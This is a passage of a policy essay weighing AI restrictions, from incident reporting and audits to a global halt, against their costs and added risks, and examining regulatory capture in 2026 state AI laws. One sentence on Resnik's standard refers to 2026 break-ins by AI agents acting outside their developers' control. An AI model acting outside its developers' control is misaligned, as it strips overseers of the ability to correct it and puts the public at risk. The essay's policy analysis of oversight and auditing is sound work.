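*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the scene to a modern pub, where the mugger wants a pint. He has no magic powers and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. His trick would work for policies too. Someone who believes the risk from AI is 3 per cent can still be mugged if asked to support a policy that would lower that risk by one part in a trillion. The relevant probability is therefore the change a policy would make to the risk, which can be tiny even when the risk itself is not.

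### Precaution in both directions

Precautionary principles are attempts to turn "better safe than sorry" into a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions. The best known comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This version supports preparing before there is proof of danger, but only through measures that are worth their cost.

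Not quite everyone accepts weak versions like this, although the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls them trivial because he thinks everyone does. Regulators and companies have often treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait, and with asbestos, people died of lung disease as a result.

Sunstein mainly targets a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulating also carries possible risks, so the strong version forbids both regulating and not regulating. The philosopher Neil Manson made a similar objection to any rule that bans an activity merely because it might lead to catastrophe, since the ban might lead to one too. For example, a ban on training large AI models could delay a treatment for a lethal pandemic, or start a war over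 a hidden data centre.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein is attacking a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe threats and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. They are right that the principle doesn't have to contradict itself. But a government that has to compare the two dangers can't decide what to do from "better safe than sorry" alone. The results proved in Stefánsson's (2018) *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* show how difficult it is to combine two plausible formulations of the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods. Yet people accept such trade-offs whenever they allow a laboratory to study a dangerous virus.

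### A rule with risk on both sides

A simple decision rule makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, *s* the share of that risk the restriction would prevent, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, *C* the cost of the restriction, and *q* the probability of an equally bad catastrophe that the restriction would add. A government should restrict if

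*p* × *s* × *L* > *C* + *q* × *L*.

Suppose the risk is 2 per cent and a restriction would prevent a tenth of it, or 0.2 percentage points. Suppose it would also add 0.3 points of risk elsewhere, for example by driving developers to work in secret with poorer safeguards. If the loss is 8 billion lives, the restriction saves 16 million lives on average and loses 24 million. If counting future generations raises the loss to 8 trillion lives, it saves 16 billion and loses 24 billion. The restriction does more harm than good however large the loss is, because the size of the loss, *L*, multiplies both the risk prevented and the risk added.

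The argument from vast stakes therefore does have a limit, but a narrower one than advocates might hope. Rearranged, the rule is

(*p* × *s* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

If the bracket is even slightly positive, a large enough loss will justify any cost. For example, with 8 billion lives at stake, a restriction that lowers the overall risk by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average. A government that will spend $10 million to save a life should therefore be willing to pay $800 billion for it. If the government also counts trillions of future people, it should be willing to pay more money than exists.

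Lesser disasters also barely affect the calculation when the loss from extinction is very large. A war that killed 80 million people would be 1 per cent as bad as losing 8 billion, so a restriction with a 5 per cent chance of causing one adds the equivalent of 0.05 percentage points to *q*. If the loss from extinction is 8 trillion lives, the same risk of war adds only 0.00005 points. Someone who gives future generations this much weight will hardly count the risk of an ordinary war against a restriction. Only side effects that could themselves lead to extinction or permanent collapse will hold them back.

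Such a person still has one reason to care about cost, which is that the money and political effort could go towards preventing other catastrophes. If spending $800 billion on pandemic defences would reduce the risk of extinction by more than one in 100,000, they should spend it there. This limit also applies however large the loss is.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, and they can't work that out from a probability of doom. For an asteroid, they can compare deflecting it with doing nothing. With AI there is no clear case of doing nothing, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. The decision rule partly avoids this problem by comparing a future with the restriction to one without it, with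 the companies' ordinary work in both. But *s* is still as much a guess as *p*, and advocates rarely state *s*.

### Do drastic measures backfire?

In Part IV of *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against drastic measures, in effect claiming that *q* is often larger than *p* × *s*. They contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI, through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Resilience prepares society to withstand harm wherever it comes from.

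They think nonproliferation would fail in practice because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Even today's most expensive models cost little compared with a state's budget, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working.

They also think restrictions would make society more fragile. If many products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did with flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if someone leaked a model or an alignment method failed. And if only a few companies could build advanced models, only their own staff would have the access that safety research requires.

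Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe a compromise would work, because they think defending against a superintelligence increases the danger from people who misuse AI, and vice versa. To defend against a superintelligence, they say, governments would concentrate power and control AI centrally, whereas defending against misuse often means making powerful AI more widely available.

In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are more open to modest restrictions. They accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help for a short time, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they say capabilities close to the best become available to the public within a few months, so a restriction adds only months of warning. That would help a hospital that needs six weeks to repair its software, but not anyone building a data centre that takes five years.

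They also point out that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders came to rely on them. This is reassuring about dangers that people can repair, as they can software flaws, but less reassuring about an AI system that people cannot contain.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that restricting AI development was likely to *increase* existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader who studies how to estimate AI risk, replied under the essay that if nobody can say how large the risk is, the two can't be confident that restrictions would raise it. He was happy with their proposal that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but he wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

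Englander is right that the claim that restrictions increase the risk needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that they reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor can still rely on their view that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify doing so, which his reply doesn't address. But that view is about who bears the burden of proof, and it gives no reason to think that a restriction would backfire.

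Much of the harm they fear also counts toward *C* in the decision rule. They describe inequality, job losses and concentrated power as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Only the points about fragility bear directly on *q*, and those depend on what kind of technology AI is. They grant that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems "appealing" and "possibly even" necessary.

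A policymaker who is unsure which view is right has to weigh both. Suppose a restriction adds 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk if AI is an ordinary technology, and removes one percentage point if superintelligence is coming. The two effects balance when the chance of superintelligence is about 9 per cent. At 20 per cent the restriction lowers the overall risk by 0.12 points, and at 5 per cent it raises the risk slightly. So the restriction could still be worth considering even if Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI is ordinary, and right about what happens if it is.

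The fear that restrictions will backfire also doesn't depend on thinking that AI is ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects that view but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because a society facing an abnormal technology can't risk slowing its own defences.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups. Three contain measures they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers to report harmful incidents, and hiring more technical experts in government. The fourth includes encouraging open releases of models, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. The fourth group fails Englander's standard because it could do harm if the risk is high. Like the halt MIRI proposes, it relies on its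 proponents being right about AI.

### Other places to draw the line

Philosophers have proposed several limits that don't require anyone to multiply probabilities. One starts from maximin, the worst-case rule that Tokson recommended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how extreme this can be. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the 5 is very unlikely. Stephen Gardiner therefore allows maximin only under four conditions:

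1. People can't estimate the probabilities, or only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees.
3. The options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves insist on Gardiner's first condition, and advocates of restrictions insist on the third. The second is the hardest to meet, because AI might cure diseases, and a dying patient cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. A halt also doesn't guarantee any minimum, since a country might break it in secret. The conditions apply much better to precautions that require people to give up very little.

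Daniel Steel's test is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. If an unproven mechanism is enough to justify a halt, then an equally unproven mechanism by which the halt leads to war is enough to forbid it. Advocates of a halt would have to show that the first is better supported. Efficiency means that a government should choose the least burdensome measure among those the principle can consistently recommend. This rules out a ban when audits would provide the same safety, but the result depends on how safe people want to be. If the target is almost no risk of extinction, advocates can say that nothing short of a halt will meet it.

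A minimum standard of evidence would at least rule out the mugger's threat. David Resnik says people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. He counts a threat as plausible if it is backed by scientific arguments such as precedent, analogy or explanatory power. After the break-ins of 2026, the threat of AI agents acting outside their developers' control easily meets that standard. The threat of a superintelligence that kills everyone has weaker support, mostly from analogy and theory, but it probably meets the standard too. But a threat that meets a minimum standard could still be used to justify anything.

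Expiry dates let people correct a mistake. Some restrictions on technology have turned out to be temporary. The US government tried to control the export of encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, before court rulings and executive action undid the policy. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention the surveillance that the FBI built up after terrorists began using dynamite, which outlasted the original threat. A law that lapses unless legislators renew it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep it. If the danger is real, though, companies that had kept collecting chips could train much larger models as soon as a cap expired. An expiry date also doesn't limit how harsh a rule is while it lasts.

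The most useful limit is to match the burden of a measure to the strength of the evidence. Alan Randall's general version is that evidence stronger than *E* of a threat more serious than *T* justifies a remedy more potent than *R*. He adds that people should accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a compatible test based on three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency decree. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

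Advocates have a serious objection to this limit. If the late-evidence premise is right and clear evidence comes only just before the harm, a government that waits for it will always adopt the strong remedies too late. But a government can prepare a restriction without imposing it. It can keep a register of large data centres, develop ways to verify how their chips are used, and pass a law that takes effect only when models reach a stated capability. These are the slow parts of a restriction. The early-preparation argument is about safeguards that take a long time to build, so it is a much stronger argument for building the means to restrict AI than for using them now.

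### From incident reports to a halt

The table below applies the decision rule to real proposals. All the numbers are illustrative. Costs are given as a percentage of the loss from the catastrophe, so if that loss were a hundred years of world output, a cost of 2 per cent would be two years' output. The fifth column gives the probability of catastrophe above which the measure is better than doing nothing, (*C*/*L* + *q*) / *s*. The last column gives that threshold when the loss is so large that the cost no longer matters.

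| Measure | Share of risk prevented | Cost | Added risk | Worthwhile above | If the loss is vast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1% | 0.00001% | 0 | 0.001% | Any probability |
| Outside audits | 2% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0.005% | Any probability |
| Licensing | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Cap on computing power | 20% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Global halt | 50% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
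| Worldwide surveillance | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 33% |

The objection that the argument has no limit is true only of the measures in the first two rows, and it matters little there because those measures are cheap. The measures in the other rows add risk, so they are justified only if the probability of danger is above some minimum, however large the possible loss.

Steel's efficiency also requires a measure to do better than cheaper ones. At a 12 per cent risk, halting AI development is better than nothing, but a cap on computing power is better still, because it has a larger benefit after subtracting its cost and added risk. The halt becomes better than the cap only above 15 per cent. People often state a probability without having worked out which policies it would commit them to. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put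 the probability of doom at only 15 per cent. On these numbers, someone with that estimate should be undecided between the cap and the halt.

At the median superforecaster's probability of 0.38 per cent, only incident reporting and audits pass. At the 3 per cent median of the tournament's AI experts, licensing comes out best. The concerned participants in the later study finished at a median of 20 per cent, where a halt comes out best. But small changes in the guesses matter a great deal. If other countries cheated, so that a halt prevented only a fifth of the risk, it would need a probability above 25 per cent. If the halt also added 10 points of risk instead of 3, that threshold would rise to 60 per cent.

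Incident reporting and audits are the easiest measures to defend because people can support them without agreeing about *p*. They also produce evidence, so under Randall's rule less evidence is required to justify them. The Australian government waited 83 days to hear about the break-in at its Medicare portal, and a legal deadline for reporting break-ins might have prevented that delay. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides support transparency and auditing, and that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action on them.

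Licensing is where the two sides part. A licensing law has two of the three marks of an extraordinary measure, since it restricts developers before any harm occurs and burdens them for what other people might do with their models. If a president imposed it by decree, it would have all three. Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is that criminals would ignore it. That is a strong objection to licensing small models that anyone can train, and a weak one to licensing a handful of very expensive systems. Licensing is easier to justify if it applies only to models that cross a tested threshold, because most developers would then never need a licence. (Whether it would help the companies already in the lead is a separate question.)

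According to the review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only AI safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They do not object to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

### Advocates who accept the costly end

Some advocates also want the expensive measures in the table. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), proposes to halt dangerous progress until AI development "can proceed without these risks".

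MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft gives the limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training using more than 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the proposed maximum. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move to a monitored site. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods, because it would let people build dangerous AI below the limits.

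If a country or group tried to build superintelligence, treaty members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. Critics will think this greatly increases *q*, since a strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. MIRI expects that governments that understood the danger might attack one another's projects even without a treaty, and says its draft is meant to give them alternatives to war. Neither side has estimated how much the treaty would raise or lower the risk of war, though the case for the halt depends heavily on the answer.

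MIRI does say where it would draw the line. Its draft agreement permits AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, sets numerical limits, requires a review every three years and lets a country withdraw with a year's notice. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, also states openly what its authors think is necessary, though it describes itself as an illustration by people who are not policymakers. But a technical body could change MIRI's thresholds unless the United States or China vetoed the change. The condition for ending the halt is also vague, because AI development always carries some risk and the published summary doesn't specify how much would be low enough.

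The halt follows easily from MIRI's view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. At a probability of 90 per cent, it passes the rule in the table by a wide margin, and it would still pass if it prevented only a tenth of the risk. The high probability is enough to support this conclusion without assuming an unlimited loss. People who put the risk at 1 per cent can accept that MIRI reasons correctly from its own premises and still reject the halt. A government would have to impose it on them too, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is not entitled to do so because of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

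The last row of the table comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If the technology made mass destruction easy enough for any individual to cause, he suggests, people might have to be watched all the time, for instance through a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears. He treats the hypothesis as one reason for such surveillance, but a reason that others could outweigh.

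Surveillance like this would be needed for AI only if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a home computer. MIRI's limits exempt most home computers, and its restrictions on research are meant to keep dangerous training from becoming possible on them. If those restrictions failed, supporters of MIRI's approach would have to either accept the risk or monitor private homes. With the table's numbers, surveillance is never better than a halt, even if catastrophe is otherwise certain, because it prevents only slightly more of the risk and adds a much larger chance of permanent tyranny.

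## Whether early rules hand power to the leading companies

A rule that makes AI safer can also protect the companies that already lead the field. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends rules to serve its own interests at the public's expense. Critics of the argument for preparing early fear that AI companies could capture regulation by warning about a danger nobody has seen.

Some costs of obeying a rule hardly depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety law costs any developer $10 million a year in audits, lawyers and extra staff. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, 2 per cent for one that takes in $500 million, and 100 per cent for a start-up that takes in $10 million. If the law drives away enough rivals, the largest company could gain more than the $10 million it spends each year, and it would then be better off with the law even if the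 law made no one safer.

Licences and standards can also hand power to the leading companies. A start-up may run out of money while it waits for a licence, but an established company can keep selling its older models. Officials who write a technical standard need help from engineers who understand the technology, and those engineers will tend to recommend what their own companies already do.

A company's warning about AI gives it more power when the warning is harder to test. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so if the developer says such models are too dangerous for just anyone to build, legislators have to rely largely on its word. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic was published with much of the key evidence redacted.

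### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his version of this argument from regulatory economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He had expected companies to want fewer costly rules, but some were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day.

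In a 1999 sequel, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that bootleggers would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, so people have to look at the details of a rule to detect their influence. He listed clues such as exemptions for existing firms, stricter requirements for new ones, and rules that prescribe a technology when they could prescribe a result. His best example is a 1977 American law that required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal celebrated along with most environmental groups.

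Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers. A month before his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to regulate AI (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers usually win, citing the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger. But banks can grow for many reasons, so their size doesn't show that the law protected them. Yandle's own theory is milder. He thought both groups got something they wanted, and cited work by the economist Sam Peltzman showing that regulators have to serve at least part of the public interest.

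The theory also applies to people who oppose rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another economist with experience in government, calls the pattern universal and applies it to deregulation. Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, which would profit from light rules. His essay also appeals to a cause many people sincerely support, preventing China from dominating AI. He tells readers to discount AI safety experts' claims because the experts are "paid to be doomers", and by the same reasoning readers should discount an investor's claims about AI.

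### The accusation against Anthropic

In an October 2025 essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he also urged AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder, and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,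 also rejected the accusation. Reid Hoffman, an investor and former OpenAI board member, took Anthropic's side, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei argued that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. That is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't cover those that train competing models, which are the ones a cartel would want to keep out. Anthropic had a better defence in SB 53, the California law it had supported that year. The law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company trying to shut out small rivals would not want them exempted.

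Sacks could be wrong about Anthropic's motives and right about the effect of the rules, or the other way round. A company's motives also reveal little about whether AI is dangerous. Suppose a company has a 90 per cent chance of warning the public if the danger is real and, because warnings are good for business, a 60 per cent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who puts the probability of danger at 20 per cent should raise it to about 27 per cent after a warning. If the company would give the warning in either case, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent, because the warning is then evidence of neither danger nor safety.

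### Who pays and who checks

The events of 2026 are a better test than anyone's motives because companies had to take positions on actual rules. The table covers five measures that lawmakers or companies proposed or adopted that year.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who is exempt | Who checks | Who could gain commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors, and developers that choose an audit | Developers that don't want one | Auditors, whom the developer may pay | Auditors, and developers that can afford an audit |
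| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers | Developers with revenue up to $500 million | Auditors the developer hires | Auditors, and smaller rivals |
| Draft federal law | Large developers | Smaller developers | Federally licensed auditors | Auditors, and companies that sell in many states if it replaces state rules |
| Amodei's plan to slow down | Companies that slow down | Companies that stay out | Evaluators inside the companies | Leaders if everyone slows, rivals if only the leaders do |
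| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Everyone else | Outside auditors and company boards | The six companies, if it heads off binding laws |

California's SB 813 became much weaker before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version that would have created a state commission to write safety standards for audits. The trade group TechNet opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to set standards for so many industries. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, which does not create a commission. A state agency will approve "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, but no developer has to hire one.

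The companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. Auditors may not take a job if a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity, or evaluate their own earlier work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

These laws can't create a cartel of AI developers, since they don't force start-ups to do anything. They could still give large companies a small advantage. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the court may consider whether the developer was audited, and large companies can more easily afford audits. The agency's working groups must also include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Competitors may expose each other's weaknesses, but they may also agree on standards that suit companies like theirs. Auditors benefit most obviously, because they get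 a new market. Licensed accountants benefit especially, because the law treats them as already meeting some of its requirements.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California laws. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a republished Axios article, described the state as "largely aligned" with the companies it regulates. But OpenAI changed its position only in the week Newsom signed the laws, after the legislature had passed SB 813, so its endorsement is weak evidence that the company shaped the laws.

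Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring developers above the revenue threshold to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for a yearly audit of whether they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic supported this bill as well. At the $10 million cost assumed earlier, a company just above the threshold would spend 2 per cent of its revenue on compliance, which is unlikely to ruin it. The leading companies keep one advantage, because each writes the plan that auditors will hold it to. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a company with billions from investors but almost no revenue could train a dangerous model and remain exempt.

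Anthropic backed a stricter bill in Massachusetts that would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, while OpenAI backed a narrower version. If stricter rules simply protected the leaders, OpenAI should have wanted the stricter bill too. Anthropic may have expected the rules to hurt OpenAI more, but then the two leaders were competing rather than acting as a cartel.

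On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. American legislators had introduced more than 600 AI bills in 47 states, so a single national law replacing them would save money for any company that sells across the country, including small ones. Yandle would still have been suspicious, since he noted that industries with national markets often prefer uniform federal rules because these can keep out newcomers. The draft federal law, which two members of Congress released in June, would make large developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year.

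Amodei's June proposal is the most likely to protect the leading companies. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would allow regulators to block the release of AI models that fail safety tests. The tests would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This would spare small developers, but a developer that wanted to catch up with the leaders would have to cross that threshold, and its models would then face the tests. A demanding approval process can also still depend too much on the company seeking approval. The FAA delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months of each other.

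In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the companies' executives endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. The accord places no burden on start-ups, but if it persuades Congress that a law is unnecessary, it will help the large companies by keeping rules weak.

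### Slowing down together

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Coordination on speed raises the more serious competition concern, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output.

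A slowdown that binds every company would help the leaders keep their places, while one among the leaders alone would help their rivals. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both improve at the same speed. If both halve their speed, the second company will need a year to reach the point where the leader is now, so the lead doubles when measured in time. If only the leader halves its speed, the second company catches up in a year.

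The reactions of other companies don't show which kind they expected. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI, posted that Amodei was right. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Altman, who runs one of the leading companies, agreed with Amodei. One would expect him to agree if a slowdown protected the leaders, but also if that summer's incidents had worried him.

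### What companies lobby for

Many large technology companies lobby against safety rules, which they would have little reason to do if the rules reliably protected them. Los Angeles Times' *California backs down on AI laws so more tech leaders don't flee* (2025) reported that technology companies had spent millions lobbying California's policymakers and had threatened to leave the state. Newsom then vetoed a bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Companies were also funding political groups to oppose state AI rules. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both helped to fund one of these groups, Leading the Future. Andreessen, who accuses companies of backing safety rules for profit, is therefore on the same side as the president of a company supposedly doing so.

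This is good evidence against a cartel, but it fits another kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to keep rules weak. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, and 13 named advocacy. The interviews show what informed people believe about the industry's influence, but they can't measure how many laws that influence changed.

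California's bills give some support to those experts. Early versions of SB 53 and of a 2025 law on companion chatbots required independent audits, but the final versions did not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a more innocent explanation, that California had no framework for deciding who was qualified to audit. Business groups had made the same complaint in a letter about AB 1405. But TechNet opposed SB 813, which would have created such a framework, and the Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless the author amended it. They may have wanted a different framework, but their opposition helped to delay any requirement for audits. Industry did not win every time. In September 2026, Newsom signed a law that requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots.

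Some supporters of safety rules have little to gain from protecting the leading companies. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators, including a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, signed a letter that September calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The evaluators among them could gain work from such rules, so Jacob Coxon is a better example. He resigned from Anthropic the same month, warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Giving up those shares is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

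Critics can make the capture charge unfalsifiable too. If a company supports a rule, they can call it a bootlegger, and if it opposes the rule, they can say it is holding out for a weaker one. To avoid this, they have to say which kind of capture they mean. If rules protect a cartel, as Andreessen argues, they should have few exemptions for small companies, and fewer new competitors should appear once they take effect. If companies use their influence to weaken rules, bills should lose their strictest requirements before they pass. By late 2026 the evidence from California and Illinois favoured the second kind of capture, but the laws were too new to show any effect on competition. Andreessen's version would look much stronger if complying with the Illinois rules cost a company just above the threshold 20 per cent of its revenue instead of 2, or if rivals stopped growing to stay below the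 threshold.

### Rules that are harder to capture

These laws are most open to capture through their auditors. SB 813 forbids tying an auditor's pay to the result of an assessment, but the developer can still choose and pay the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, said evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

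Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed this idea, which would make it harder for any developer, including Anthropic, to punish an honest evaluator. The fund would also have to choose the evaluators, because otherwise developers could still pick the most lenient ones. The researchers' letter adds that several groups should evaluate each company, with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what the evaluators write. A developer would find it much harder to influence several groups than one.

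Legal requirements alone won't make audits rigorous. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent companies from testing merely for show. Publishing the results would help, because other evaluators could then find the weak audits. Some details have to stay secret, such as instructions for an attack that still works. SB 813 has a useful rule for redactions. Approved auditors who remove information from their required annual reports must describe what kind it was, explain why they removed it, and keep the original for five years.

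Published evidence would also let outsiders check whether the danger justifies the rule. Yandle thought new information could undo a regulation if voters learned that the regulation cost them more than it gave them. An expiry date would make legislators look at that information before they renewed the rule. They could also review the thresholds then, to make sure rising revenue or cheaper computing power had not brought small developers under rules meant for the leading companies.

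Rules should also specify the result and leave the method to the developer. A law could require that a model fail to break into certain test systems, without specifying how its developer ensures this. A start-up with a cheaper safeguard could then compete on equal terms. If a law instead required the monitoring software that OpenAI or Anthropic already uses, it would resemble the rule on scrubbers.

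The safest way to arrange a slowdown is for a government to set a public limit and apply it to every developer above the same threshold. This would still tend to preserve the leaders' positions, so the government should give a reason for it and an end date. If companies coordinate without a law, they should share only what safety requires, such as reports of dangerous behaviour and methods for preventing it, and should not discuss prices, customers or commercial plans. They can also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. Small developers and companies that publish open models should be able to object before the department answers, because they would lose the most if the agreement turned out to be a cartel.
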